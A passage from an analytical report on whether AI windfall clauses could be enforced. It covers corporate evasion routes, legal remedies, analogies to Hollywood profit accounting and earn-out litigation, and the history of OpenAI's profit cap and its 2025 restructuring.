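At 2025 GWP, a signatory that earns $2 trillion owes $174 billion. If it split its business into two subsidiaries that each earned $1 trillion, and the clause treated them separately, each would owe about $9 billion. Twenty subsidiaries earning $100 billion each would owe nothing.

O'Keefe and his co-authors would therefore have the parent company sign, and add together the profits of the parent and all its subsidiaries. Accounting rules similarly require a parent's *consolidated accounts* to include the earnings of every company in which it holds a majority. A clause can count profits wherever the group earns them, including in the kind of offshore subsidiaries that have helped American companies postpone tax.

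The safeguard depends on who signs. A parent company can easily take responsibility for its subsidiaries because it controls them, but a subsidiary's promise to cover its parent or a sister company is harder to enforce. A developer that belongs to a larger group could therefore sign alone and leave the rest of the group unbound. A signatory could also reduce what it owes by keeping its stake in the company that earns the windfall below a majority. If it holds 49%, its own accounts will normally show only 49% of the profit, and friendly investors could hold the remaining shares.

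O'Keefe and colleagues point to two general rules of American law as a fallback. Creditors can ask a court to undo a transfer that a debtor made to keep assets from them, and the parties to a contract must perform it in good faith.

### Paying shareholders first

A company might instead hand its cash to shareholders and tell the distributor that nothing is left. This would not reduce the debt, because the clause counts profit before dividends, but it could leave the company unable to pay.

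Delaware law makes it difficult for a company to avoid paying by giving the money to its shareholders as dividends. A corporation must normally pay dividends out of its *surplus*, roughly what remains of its assets after subtracting its debts and its basic capital. A binding obligation under the clause is a debt, so the company has to leave enough to cover it. However, a company without a surplus can still pay "nimble dividends" out of recent profits. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest closing this gap by requiring the company to pay the distributor first. That should work if the clause is legally binding, but a purely moral pledge creates no debt to subtract.

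### Selling the AI

A signatory could sell its AI to a company that has not signed. O'Keefe and his co-authors reply that the price would count as profit, so the clause would take a share of it. Suppose the AI is worth $30 trillion and the clause takes a tenth of its earnings, leaving shareholders with $27 trillion. If they sold the AI for $28 trillion, the clause would take a tenth of the price and leave them with only $25.2 trillion. Shareholders gain from a sale only if the buyer pays more than $30 trillion, and then the distributor also gets more.

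This reasoning assumes that the clause takes the same share of the price as it would have taken of the profits, but under the 2020 brackets the share rises with the amount a company makes in a year. A company that sold its AI for $30 trillion in one year would reach the 50% bracket and owe about $11 trillion, so a late sale is even less attractive than O'Keefe and his co-authors suggest.

A company could, however, avoid most of the expected payment by selling early. Suppose a research division holds the 1% chance of $50 trillion from the earlier example. It is worth $500 billion today, and a clause that takes a tenth costs shareholders $50 billion. If the signatory sells the division for $500 billion and has no other profits, the price is well below the windfall threshold and the company owes only about $4 billion. Its shareholders are $46 billion better off, before tax, than if it had kept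 the division, and the distributor has no claim on the buyer if the research succeeds. To prevent this, the clause would have to forbid such a sale unless the buyer also accepted the clause.

The company can also transfer the AI without being paid for it. In a spin-off, it would move its AI business into a new company and give that company's shares to its own existing shareholders. The same people would still own the AI, but the old company would have made no profit on the transfer. Unless the clause binds the new company, the distributor would lose its claim to the AI's profits.

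When shareholders sell their shares, the money goes to them and the company again records no profit. An ordinary sale does not weaken the clause, because the company still has to honour it and buyers will offer less for the shares. A takeover by a non-signatory is more dangerous, because the new owner could move the AI into another part of its group, and a contract cannot bind a parent company that never agreed to it. To prevent this, the signatory would have to promise in advance not to accept a takeover unless the buyer signed the clause.

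Staff are harder to hold, because a clause cannot stop them from resigning. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and a team that knows how to build a valuable system can take much of that knowledge to a new firm. But the clause would rarely be their main reason for leaving. A researcher who owns 0.1% of a signatory and could own 5% of a start-up would be tempted to leave anyway, and avoiding a clause that takes a tenth of the windfall adds little to the temptation. The old company's shareholders lose when such staff leave, so they will usually resist unless the new firm lets them invest.

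O'Keefe and his co-authors also rely on fiduciary duty, since directors who sold the AI too cheaply would be failing their shareholders. But that duty protects the distributor only when its interests match the shareholders'. In a spin-off or an early sale, the shareholders gain at the distributor's expense, so fiduciary duty gives directors a reason to use any loophole in the contract.

### Spending the profits on growth

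If a company makes $2 trillion before research costs and spends half of it on research, it reports a profit of $1 trillion and owes about $9 billion instead of $174 billion. Spending on buildings and computers reduces reported profit more slowly, because accountants spread the cost over several years.

The company has spent $1 trillion on research to avoid paying $165 billion, so it gains only if the research is worth more than $835 billion. The distributor may not lose in the long run, because if the research earns 10% a year, the eventual payment grows about as fast as shareholders discount it. But people who have lost their jobs need the money now, and a company can postpone its profits for decades. Its shareholders could become extremely rich before it reports a windfall, by selling their stock at a price that reflects the profits to come.

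O'Keefe and colleagues recognise that a badly designed clause could encourage unnecessary spending, and they propose gradual brackets partly to prevent this. They also want future versions to let companies reinvest prudently without a penalty. These aims conflict, because any allowance for prudent reinvestment also protects imprudent reinvestment. A trigger based on the company's value would catch a company that grew without reporting profits, but the company might then owe money it did not have.

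### Leike's objection

Each of these gaps has a plausible remedy, but the drafters have to think of it decades in advance. The AI safety researcher Jan Leike wrote a critique in 2020, which O'Keefe published under the name Cullen (*Jan Leike*, 2022). Leike imagines a signatory that earns $11 trillion in one year and argues that it could rationally spend up to $10 trillion on legal fees to escape that year's payment alone. The drafters must work long before the windfall, which may never come, and he considers even $10 million an extravagant budget for them. He calls this imbalance a "legal offense/defense ratio" of 1 to 1,000,000.

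Leike says that he made up the numbers, and they fit Bostrom's version of the clause better than the 2020 one. Bostrom would have the company give up everything above $1 trillion, which is $10 trillion. Under the 2020 brackets, with GWP at $100 trillion, it would owe:

0.01 × $0.9 trillion + 0.2 × $9 trillion + 0.5 × $1 trillion = about $2.3 trillion

That reduces the ratio to about 1 to 230,000. But this correction is not very reassuring, because a company that defeats the clause may also avoid every later payment. At a discount rate of 10%, avoiding $2.3 trillion a year forever is worth about $23 trillion.

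Leike looked for legal battles this unequal and found none. Under the Tobacco Master Settlement Agreement, cigarette companies had to pay American states $206 billion over 25 years, and the states' legal fees came to more than $8 billion. For the states to have outspent them by a million to one, the companies would have had to spend only about $8,000 on their defence.

The "McLibel" case was more lopsided. In 1990, McDonald's sued two campaigners, a part-time bar worker and an unemployed postal worker, over leaflets that accused it of destroying rainforests and mistreating animals. The campaigners represented themselves and spent about £30,000 over ten years, while McDonald's reportedly spent several million dollars. The campaigners lost, although the judge upheld some of their claims, and the European Court of Human Rights later found that the trial had been unfair. Leike puts even this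 gap at less than 1,000 to 1. He concludes that nobody knows whether the legal system could cope with a contest a thousand times more unequal.

But his ratio compares the cost of drafting a contract with the sum at stake, while his cases compare what two sides spent on a dispute. A distributor can spend far more on enforcing a clause than anyone spent on writing it. Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, pointed out to Leike that the beneficiaries would also have a reason to spend trillions, if they could raise the money.

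### Giving the distributor a better chance

Brad West, in a reply to Cullen, argued that legal spending has diminishing returns. Once a company has hired the best lawyers and examined all the evidence, the result depends mostly on the judge and the facts. That is probably true, but spending more can still be worthwhile when the company owes so much. If it owes $2.3 trillion, another $1 billion of legal work saves it money on average if that work raises its chance of avoiding payment by 0.05 percentage points.

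Paolo Bova, who co-wrote the model of a race under a windfall clause, expected that an economy capable of producing such profits would contain other very wealthy actors, including governments, and that some of them might help enforce the clause against the company. He was unsure, because governments already benefiting from AI might have other priorities.

O'Keefe agreed with Bova and said he was not very persuaded by Leike's critique. He thought the worst arrangement would require a huge number of people to sue individually, whereas a single distributor with a claim to the whole sum would have a strong reason to sue.

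The distributor would also need money to fund a lawsuit before winning it, and could save some from the small payments due below the windfall threshold. If a signatory's profits doubled each year from 0.1% of GWP, it would pay about $13 billion in total before reaching 1%. A distributor that saved a tenth of that would have about $1.3 billion for legal costs. The company could still outspend it many times over, but the distributor would be far better funded than the McLibel defendants were.

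O'Keefe strongly favoured *fee-shifting*, a provision that makes the company pay the legal costs of anyone trying to enforce the clause. If the company pays only after it loses, the distributor must first finance years of litigation, so a better provision would require the company to advance the money. The 2020 report also suggests giving the distributor access to any AI that would help the company in court. That would be valuable if AI systems did most of the legal work, but the distributor would be taking legal advice from a system the company built.

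He also suggested copying *covenants* from loan agreements. These are promises about how a borrower will behave while it owes money. An accounting covenant could require a signatory to keep its books in an agreed way, and a domicile covenant could restrict where it has its legal home. An indemnity could make the signatory compensate the distributor for specified losses.

Covenants could also cover the spin-offs, early sales and takeovers described above. The distributor would then have to prove only that the company had reorganised without permission, not that it had done so to cheat the distributor. It could also object before the windfall, while the company was still small enough to worry about losing. But covenants also make the clause harder to agree to, because directors who would happily promise a share of an unlikely fortune may refuse to give a charity a veto over mergers for the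 next forty years.

O'Keefe's "gold standard" was to turn the promise into a security, a financial claim that its owner can sell. He did not explain why, but a sale could bring in allies. If the distributor sold a tenth of its claim on the $5 trillion company in the 2020 example, the buyers would stand to receive $49 billion a year and have their own reasons to sue. A fall in the security's price could also give early warning that investors doubted the company would pay. Leike notes some precedent in the financial products that several states created based on their tobacco payments.

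Selling too much of the claim would defeat the clause's purpose. Based on the corrected estimate of the clause's expected cost, investors might pay about $1 billion today for the right to all the payments. If the windfall then arrived, $488 billion a year would go to those investors instead of the public.

### When the payer defines profit

For decades, Hollywood studios have signed contracts under which they owe others a share of "profit" and also decide what counts as profit. The comparison with windfall clauses is this report's own, and the two kinds of contract differ in important ways.

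Paramount's comedy *Coming to America* (1988) sold more than $350 million in tickets. The humorist Art Buchwald proved in court that the film came from his story, which entitled him and his producing partner, Alain Bernheim, to 19% of its net profits. Paramount said there were none. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Murphy Movie Made Millions But Stayed in Red, Studio Ledgers Say*, the studio's share of the ticket money was $151 million. The studio kept 35% of this as a distribution fee, which did not count as income for the film. The film's star, Eddie Murphy, received 15% of the receipts, which counted as a cost. He called shares of net profit "monkey points" because they were worthless.

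Paramount's auditors calculated a loss of $18 million, while Buchwald's calculated a profit of $39.8 million, the Los Angeles Times (1990) reported. In December 1990 a judge held that seven provisions of Paramount's formula were unconscionable, meaning too unfair to enforce. One charged 15% for the studio's overheads on top of 15% for those of Murphy's company, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Hollywood's Ledger Domain* (1991).

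The partners gained little from winning. They had asked for $6.2 million, but the judge awarded them $900,000 between them, based on the market value of their work, USA Today's *Decisionline* (1992) reported. Paramount appealed, and the two sides settled for $825,000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Buchwald, Paramount Settle Film Dispute*. Buchwald's lawyer had already put the legal bill at over $1 million in early 1991, so fee-shifting would have made a large difference.

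Goldberg (1997) argues in *The Net Profits Puzzle* that these contracts can benefit both sides, so the studios were not simply cheating. Writers and producers usually sign before a film has a star. They accept that a star may later take much of the revenue, because a star also makes the film more likely to be made and to succeed. In Goldberg's account, "net profit" is a term the parties define and has little to do with profit in the ordinary sense. In a 1994 case about *Batman*, another court rejected the argument that had worked for Buchwald. A court could therefore enforce a formula that gave a windfall clause's distributor almost nothing.

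The producers of *The Walking Dead* had even less protection. Their contracts with the television company AMC promised them a share of "modified adjusted gross receipts", which AMC had not yet defined when they signed, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Kirkman v. AMC Film Holdings LLC* (2020). AMC wrote the definition later. In 2020 a judge ruled that AMC's definition applied, Law & Crime reported in *Judge Rules Against Walking Dead Creator and Producers in Lawsuit*.

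The producers then argued that AMC had breached its duty of good faith by designing the formula to deprive them of income. The court let this claim go ahead, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Kirkman v. AMC Film Holdings* (2021), but a news story carried by IMDb reported that a judge later rejected it. This is discouraging for O'Keefe and his co-authors, who rely on the same duty as a fallback. The story also reported that Frank Darabont, who created the television series, and his agency had settled their own case for $200 million. They could point to a specific term on dealings between AMC's affiliates, and New York courts' *Darabont v. AMC Network Entertainment LLC* (2021) describes a dispute over whether it limited the fee AMC assumed its own network was paying for the show. The settlement doesn't prove that the term was decisive, but specific rules would protect a distributor better than a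 general duty of good faith.

A windfall clause can avoid the worst of these problems by basing payments on the profit in a company's audited accounts. An independent body writes the accounting rules, and managers of a listed company usually want to report high profits to shareholders. A film studio has no such reason to report a high net profit on a single film to people who are owed a share of that profit.

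Real costs can still reduce audited profit. Murphy's share of the receipts was one such cost, and an AI company that promised its founders a percentage of revenue would report a lower profit under any accounting standard. Each special allowance, for reinvestment or for taxes, would also make the clause rely less on audited profit and more on its own formula. By 1991, Hollywood's formulas were 18 to 25 pages long. James Stewart's contract for *Winchester '73* (1950) simply gave him half of whatever the film earned above twice its production cost. A windfall clause that simple would sometimes charge a company more than seemed fair, but it would leave far fewer deductions to argue about.

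## Would a court make the company pay?

Suppose a signatory's audited accounts show a profit of $2 trillion for the year, and nobody has found a loophole. Under the 2020 formula, the company owes $174 billion. If it refuses to pay and the distributor sues, the distributor first has to show that the promise is legally binding.

### Is the promise binding?

Courts in the United States and England do not usually enforce a bare promise to make a gift. A contract needs *consideration*, meaning each side gives or promises something in return. O’Keefe and colleagues suggest that the distributor could promise to publicise the company's giving and set up charitable programmes, which would make the clause an ordinary contract.

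American law can bind the company even if the distributor promises nothing in return. The Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of the law, includes a rule called *promissory estoppel*, which makes a promise binding if the person making it should have expected someone to rely on it, someone did, and only enforcement can avoid injustice. The Restatement does not require proof of reliance if the promise is to a charity. In one of its illustrations, a donor promises a university $100,000 in five yearly instalments and dies after paying two. The university continues its fundraising campaign, and the donor's estate owes the rest.

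California and New York still require someone to have acted in reliance on the promise. O'Keefe and colleagues think that creating a distributor, or persuading another developer to sign, would be enough. But a claim based on reliance, known as promissory estoppel, is weaker than a contract claim because the Restatement lets a court limit the remedy "as justice requires". A judge might order the company to reimburse the distributor for the few million dollars it had spent on preparations, but refuse to award the $174 billion.

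*England & Wales & Windfalls*, part of an unfinished series by a law student, examines the same question in English law. Promissory estoppel cannot support a claim on its own, but the parties can sign a *deed*, a formal document that binds without consideration. They can also have the distributor give something small in return, such as a token payment, since English courts do not ask whether the exchange was fair. The student suggests doing both. A competent lawyer could therefore make the clause binding when drafting it.

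### Could shareholders stop the payment?

Even if the directors want to pay, a shareholder could ask a Delaware court for an *injunction*, an order forbidding the payment. The shareholder would argue that giving away $174 billion breaches the directors' fiduciary duty. To get a permanent injunction, the shareholder must win that argument and show both that the payment would cause irreparable harm and that fairness favours stopping it. Harm is irreparable if money could not adequately compensate for it.

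O'Keefe and colleagues expect the shareholder to lose the legal argument, because a court should judge the directors by what the promise cost when they made it. If the shareholder won that argument, they add, the court would still have to consider irreparable harm and fairness. Losing money is not normally irreparable harm, but Delaware courts appear to treat any threatened breach of fiduciary duty as such. The result would then depend on fairness, and courts are reluctant to take away an innocent third party's contractual rights.

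In 2012, shareholders challenged the energy company El Paso's agreement to merge with Kinder Morgan. The judge thought they would probably win the legal argument and suffer irreparable harm. But he refused an injunction that would have let El Paso look for a better offer and then hold Kinder Morgan to the deal if none appeared. He refused because Kinder Morgan had never agreed to those terms. In an earlier case, a court did block an agreement between the cosmetics company Revlon and a friendly bidder. O'Keefe and colleagues explain that the court did not see the bidder as truly innocent, because the agreement was meant to shut out a rival.

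These precedents are less reassuring for a charity than for a company like Kinder Morgan. They mostly concern buyers that had agreed to pay for what they would receive, and in two of the cases the judges compared them to good-faith buyers of property. A distributor that had given only publicity in return would have a weaker fairness argument, and one with the signatory's executives on its board might not look innocent. But a court can also consider harm to the public, and cancelling a payment this large would cause a great deal of it.

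The time limit on challenges gives the distributor better protection. Under the doctrine of *laches*, a court can reject a claim that the plaintiff waited too long to bring. Delaware courts normally allow three years from the alleged wrong for claims about fiduciary duty, even if the shareholder did not know about the wrong. In *Kahn v. Seaboard*, a shareholder sued in 1990 over a ten-year shipping contract from 1986, arguing that each payment was a new wrong. The court replied that payments under an existing contract are "legal obligations, not wrongs". O'Keefe and colleagues conclude that shareholders would have three years from the signing of a windfall clause to challenge it.

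A recent decision supports this conclusion. In 2023, a pension fund challenged an agreement that the investment bank Moelis had signed with its founder in 2014. A lower court struck down parts of the agreement, but in January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court ruled that the fund had sued too late (Hoggatt, Hoschander and Goudiss 2026, *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Invalidation Of Stockholder Agreement*). The court rejected the view that the agreement was an ongoing violation and applied the three-year time limit (Saul Ewing, *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Key Corporate Governance Ruling*).

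Laches protects only *voidable* acts, which stand unless someone successfully challenges them, and not *void* acts, which never had legal force. *Moelis & Co. v. W. Palm Beach Firefighters’ Pension Fund* (O'Connell and Lagoumis, 2026) explains that an act is voidable rather than void if the company had any lawful way to do it. A windfall clause should meet this test because Delaware law expressly allows corporations to give to charity.

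Shareholders would therefore probably have until the end of 2029 to challenge a clause signed at the end of 2026. They would have little reason to sue in those years, while the promise still cost the company little. A later amendment might give them another chance, so the parties should be wary of renegotiating once a windfall looks likely.

### What would the distributor win?

The time limit does not help if the company itself refuses to pay. *England & Wales & Windfalls* concludes that English law offers no valuable remedy for breach of a windfall clause, and the student considers this the clause's most serious legal weakness.

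The usual remedy is *damages*, a sum meant to put the injured party where it would have been if the other side had kept its promise. English courts award damages only for losses that both sides could have recognised, when they signed, as a "not unlikely" result of a breach. If the loss depends on what might have happened, the judge estimates the chances but ignores any that are "remote speculation".

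Suppose a signatory breaks its contract by moving a research division to a company outside the clause, and the division has a 1% chance of being worth $50 trillion. The distributor loses a claim worth $50 billion on average. A judge who accepts that estimate might award $50 billion, but one who finds a $50 trillion company implausible might award almost nothing. The distributor would also have to prove its case with technical evidence that the signatory holds and may have tried to hide.

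The court could instead order *specific performance*, which would make the company do what it promised. English judges grant this remedy at their discretion and may refuse it if they think damages are adequate, as they well might for a promise to pay money. They will not grant it to a distributor that gave nothing in return, even if the promise is in a deed. They also will not order the company to break a contract with a buyer that acted in good faith. An injunction could prevent a sale, but the company can transfer software rights before the distributor finds out. The student therefore suggests that the contract require notice, even if only a day's, before certain transfers.

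*Expert determination* could solve the problem of sceptical judges. The contract would name specialists in AI, economics and law to estimate the lost chance, and courts rarely overturn such decisions. But a developer would want sceptics on the panel, and experts already disagree widely about the future of AI. People who seem well informed in 2026 may also be poor forecasters by the time of a dispute. The contract could instead let an independent body choose the panel later, though the company would still know more about its own technology than the panel.

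The contract could also state that both sides consider a windfall a realistic possibility, so the company could not later dismiss it as speculation. The student thinks an English court would probably consider this a *penalty*, a term that punishes a breach "out of all proportion" to the other side's legitimate interest, and refuse to enforce it. A term that fixed damages at $50 billion could meet the same objection, because the distributor had a 99% chance of receiving nothing anyway.

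The company could also promise the distributor a special class of shares that the distributor could not buy elsewhere. English courts are more willing to order specific performance when money cannot buy a substitute. The contract could name specific performance as the main remedy. That term probably would not bind a judge, but the judge might give it some weight, and it might discourage the company from breaking its promise.

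### When the money is already due

These problems mostly disappear once the windfall has arrived. The distributor can then sue for the *agreed sum*, in what English lawyers call a claim in debt. It has to prove the terms of the contract, the company's profit and the size of the world economy, but it doesn't have to prove a loss, so it doesn't matter whether the windfall was foreseeable. The penalty rule does not apply either, because the company owes the $174 billion for earning a profit, not for breaking a promise.

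The student sets debt claims aside because payments under a windfall clause are too speculative. That is true before a windfall, but once the accounts are final, the payment is no more speculative than a tax bill. The student also accepts that a distributor suing for overdue payments would have no difficulty with remoteness. The strength of a claim therefore depends on what the company has done:

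| What the company does | What the distributor can claim | What it has to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Earns $2 trillion and does not pay | The agreed sum, $174 billion | The company's profit and GWP |
| Reports too little profit | The agreed sum, based on the true profit | What the accounts should have shown |
| Transfers its AI before a windfall, in breach of the contract | Damages for a lost chance | How likely and how large the windfall was |
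| Refuses to issue promised shares | An order to issue them | That money is not an adequate substitute |

The objection from English law is strongest for early transfers, which are also among the cheapest ways to escape a clause. A drafter could reduce the problem by allowing the company to transfer its research division to a non-signatory if it first paid the distributor a tenth of what independent experts judged the division's chance of a windfall to be worth. For the division in the example, that would be $50 billion. The distributor could then claim this as an agreed sum, because it would be the price of a permitted transfer rather than a punishment for breaking the contract. If the price seemed extravagant, a court might still treat it as a punishment, whatever the contract called it. In a spin-off, which raises no cash, the company could pay in shares of the new business.

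The company still has a reason to fight a claim for an agreed sum in court. If it loses, it pays what it already owed, plus legal costs and perhaps interest. If it has a one in ten chance of winning, refusing to pay $174 billion saves it $17.4 billion on average, before those extra costs. Lawyers and economists call this an *efficient breach*, because breaking the contract costs less than keeping it.

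A surcharge could remove this advantage. If *p* is the company's chance of winning, the surcharge must be at least:

*p* / (1 − *p*)

If the company has a one in ten chance of winning, the surcharge needed is 11%, or about $19 billion on top of the original debt. If it has an even chance, the surcharge needed is 100%, which a court would be much more likely to reject as a penalty. Clear drafting therefore reduces the company's chance of winning and makes a modest surcharge sufficient.

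### Do courts enforce promises like this?

There is no signed windfall clause to test, so the best evidence comes from other contracts. This report's own comparison is with the *earn-out*, an extra payment that the buyer of a business often agrees to make if the business later reaches a target. In both cases, the payment depends on an uncertain event, and the party that would owe the money has a lot of control over whether that event happens.

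In 2019, the healthcare company Johnson & Johnson (J&J) bought Auris Health, which made surgical robots. It paid $3.4 billion in cash and promised up to $2.35 billion more if the business reached ten milestones, eight for regulatory approvals and two for sales. J&J also promised to support Auris's robots as it would its own "priority" devices.

Will (2024), the trial judge in *Fortis Advisors LLC v. Johnson & Johnson*, found that J&J broke that promise almost immediately. It made Auris's iPlatform robot compete against Verb, a robot J&J was already developing. iPlatform won, but J&J then combined the two and used iPlatform largely as a source of parts. Will also found that J&J saw the resulting delays as beneficial because it could avoid the earn-out. The business missed every milestone, and J&J paid none of the $2.35 billion.

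Fortis Advisors sued in 2020 on behalf of Auris's former shareholders. After a ten-day trial, Will awarded them more than $1 billion, including interest. In *Johnson & Johnson v. Fortis Advisors LLC*, the Delaware Supreme Court upheld most of her decision on 12 January 2026 but reversed the part about the first milestone, which would have paid $400 million if iPlatform had reached it (LeGrow, 2026). Selendy Gay (2026), the law firm that represented Fortis, reports that the final judgment two weeks later was for about $811 million and calls it the largest award of its kind in Delaware's history.

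This is good evidence that courts will hold a very large company to an expensive promise about an uncertain event. The judges also decided what would have happened if J&J had kept its promise. A distributor would need a court to answer the same kind of question after an early transfer. But a 1% chance of a $50 trillion company is far more speculative than the J&J case, because Auris's robots already existed and the contract set a payment for each milestone.

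Courts do not always side with the party claiming an earn-out. Law360's *Catching Up With Delaware's Chancery Court* reported that a judge had rejected a claim for nearly $68 million by Suresh Katta, the founder of Saama Technologies, and awarded the company about $7.3 million.

Auris's shareholders also had to wait for the final judgment, which came nearly seven years after the sale and more than five years after they sued. If a signatory withheld $174 billion a year for five years, it would owe $870 billion before interest, and people who needed the money would have gone without it. The contract could require the company to pay disputed sums into an account held by a neutral party. This would stop the company from profiting by delay, although the distributor would still have to wait for a decision.

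The reason for the partial reversal matters for windfall clauses too. The first milestone required iPlatform to get approval through a route for devices similar to ones already on the market, but the US regulator then required a different route for new kinds of device. Will held that J&J's duty of good faith obliged it to pursue the second route. LeGrow disagreed, saying that this duty fills gaps in a contract only when the parties could not have anticipated what happened, not when events were foreseeable but unlikely. The court thought Auris should have secured this protection "at the bargaining table", as Holmes, Halper and colleagues (2026) note in *Delaware Supreme Court’s Earnout Decision Reinforces Primacy of Contract*.

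O'Keefe and colleagues rely on the same duty as a fallback against evasion. After this decision, it would probably do little against the tactics they described, because a company could cite their 2020 report as proof that those tactics were foreseeable. English law may not offer much more protection, since *England & Wales & Windfalls* describes English courts as hostile to broad duties of good faith and recommends banning particular conduct explicitly.

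Specific terms worked well for Auris. Both sides understood that J&J had only one comparable priority device, an orthopaedic robot called Velys, so the court could compare how J&J had treated Velys and Auris's device. The contract also forbade J&J from acting with intent to avoid the earn-out. A windfall clause could include a similar ban and require the signatory to deal with its affiliates on the terms it offers outsiders.

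### Could the company ignore the court?

A judgment has little effect if the company can ignore it. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that a signatory with a windfall would be one of the most powerful actors in the world. It might bribe or threaten judges, witnesses and lawmakers, or use its technology to overwhelm its opponents in court.

The company might be able to escape the clause legally if a government wanted to release it. UK competition law automatically voids arrangements that restrict competition, and these can include public announcements that tell rivals how a company will behave. *England & Wales & Windfalls* considers it unlikely that a regulator could apply this rule to several developers that signed and publicised windfall clauses. But a government that wanted to tax the windfall might press the regulator to void the clauses, and a successful developer would have little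 reason to object.

The developer could face a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. If the company that owes $174 billion a year had a turnover of $4 trillion, the maximum fine would be $400 billion, or a little over two years of payments under the clause. After that, it would owe the distributor nothing. To reduce the risk, the student advises signatories not to publicise the clause heavily or encourage rivals to sign, although publicity is how a signatory would earn goodwill.

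Openly defying a court would be risky even for a company this powerful. It would still need courts to protect its property and make its customers pay, and its shareholders' claim to the profits is itself a legal right. A government could also seize its bank accounts and buildings to enforce a judgment. But the government might not want to do that to its most valuable company, especially if most of the money would go abroad.

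O'Keefe and colleagues recommend choosing courts with wide reach in countries with stable legal systems, possibly more than one, and suggest giving the distributor a stake in the company. They add that the clause itself would slightly reduce the company's power, but the company would still keep most of its profit. They admit that these measures cannot guarantee payment. A breakdown in the rule of law would cause much larger problems than an unpaid charity, and they acknowledge that the rule of law depends on much more than the design of a windfall clause.

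## What became of OpenAI's profit cap?

OpenAI is the only leading developer to have written a limit on investors' profits into its legal structure. The limit lasted from 2019 to 2025, when the nonprofit that stood to receive the excess profits gave up its right to them in exchange for shares. No court struck the limit down, and OpenAI never refused a payment that was due.

### How the cap worked

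OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. By 2019 it thought it would need about $10 billion to build *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), which it defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Donors had given it only $137 million in cash, according to OpenAI (2024). It therefore set up a for-profit company under the nonprofit's control and sold investors stakes in it.

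Each investor negotiated a cap in advance. The cap of 100 times the investment applied only to the first round, and OpenAI expected to offer lower multiples later. That round raised more than $100 million, so its investors had a claim on at least $10 billion. Fortune (2019) reported that Microsoft invested $1 billion the same year but was not part of the first round. Employees had caps too, and the nonprofit owned whatever was left once everyone had reached their cap.

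The nonprofit would therefore have been paid last, except on a small capped stake of its own. It could also have waited a very long time. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) notes that investors had been warned that the company might never make a profit and could reinvest all its cash in research.

A cap based on a multiple of investment also leaves less for charity as a company raises more money. If a company raises $10 billion with a cap of ten times, investors have first claim on $100 billion. If it raises $500 billion, they have first claim on $1 trillion even with a cap of two times. In 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company needed hundreds of billions of dollars and might eventually need trillions.

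Altman told Congress in 2023 that "binding legal commitments" capped profits, as former employees, lawyers and nonprofit leaders pointed out in Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* (2025). But OpenAI had left itself room to change the structure from the start, saying in its 2019 announcement that it might "update our implementation as the world changes".

### How OpenAI removed it

OpenAI may have loosened the cap well before abandoning it. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* cites 2023 reports in The Information and The Economist that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025, and adds that OpenAI had not acknowledged the change. If the increases compounded, a cap of 100 times an investment would become 619 times after ten years. The nonprofit would then receive excess profits only if OpenAI's value outgrew claims that were growing by 20% a year.

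In December 2024, OpenAI proposed turning its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares. The new corporation would run the business, while the nonprofit would own some of the shares and fund work in health care, education and science. Fortune (2024) reported that the nonprofit would no longer control the company.

The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is headquartered, had the power to challenge this plan. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that the state's attorney general legally represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, here "all of humanity". After talks with both offices, OpenAI (2025) announced in May that the nonprofit would keep control after all, though the cap would still be removed.

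Both attorneys general agreed in October 2025 not to object. In return, the nonprofit kept the sole power to appoint the company's directors, who must consider only OpenAI's mission when deciding safety and security issues. A committee of the nonprofit's board can halt the release of a model.

These conditions protect the nonprofit's control more than its money. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, hired the investment bank Moelis to analyse the deal, and one of her aims was fair financial treatment for the nonprofit. But her announcement gives no estimate of what the right to excess profits was worth. In the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the state relies on OpenAI's assurance that the terms were financially fair or reasonable to the nonprofit. OpenAI must give California 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to certain changes, such as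 a change of control, but a change to the nonprofit's right to further shares is not among them.

### What the nonprofit received

The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the company. OpenAI's *Our structure* put the stake at about $130 billion, which implies that the whole company was worth $500 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. All of them now own ordinary shares with no limit on what they can earn.

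The Foundation also received a *warrant*, a right to obtain more shares later. It will receive these shares if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, which would require average growth of about 17% a year until 2040. The further the price is above that level, the more shares the Foundation gets. OpenAI calls the additional equity "significant" but has not disclosed the amount.

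In Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), the same critics worried that the warrant would give the Foundation a reason to favour speed over caution. Whether it would depends on when the price is measured. OpenAI's description refers to the price when the warrant expires, so reaching the target early would earn the Foundation nothing extra, and a disaster before then could make the warrant worthless. But the Foundation would still gain from faster growth if the company would otherwise miss the target.

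The exchange clearly helped the Foundation in one way, by letting it raise money without waiting for investors to reach their caps. Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, described this as a path to major resources "before AGI arrives" (Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*). The Foundation announced a $25 billion commitment to curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI, but did not say when it would spend the money. By September 2026 its stake was worth close to $200 billion, according to Not For Private Gain (2026).

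### The cap against the stake

Suppose that investors and employees had capped claims totaling $1 trillion. The table compares what the nonprofit would get under the cap with what it would get from a 26% stake. It leaves out the warrant, the nonprofit's small capped stake and any new shares the company might issue.

| Value of the company | Nonprofit's share under the cap | Value of a 26% stake |
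|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | Nothing | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | Nothing | $260 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | $350 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

Under the cap, the nonprofit gets nothing until the company is worth $1 trillion, and then every further dollar. With the stake, it gets 26 cents of every dollar from the beginning. If capped claims are *C*, the two are equal when the company's value is:

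*C* / (1 − 0.26) = *C* / 0.74

The change therefore helps the charity if OpenAI becomes an ordinary success, even a very large one. It costs the charity a great deal if OpenAI becomes the most valuable company in history by a wide margin, which is the outcome windfall clauses are meant for.

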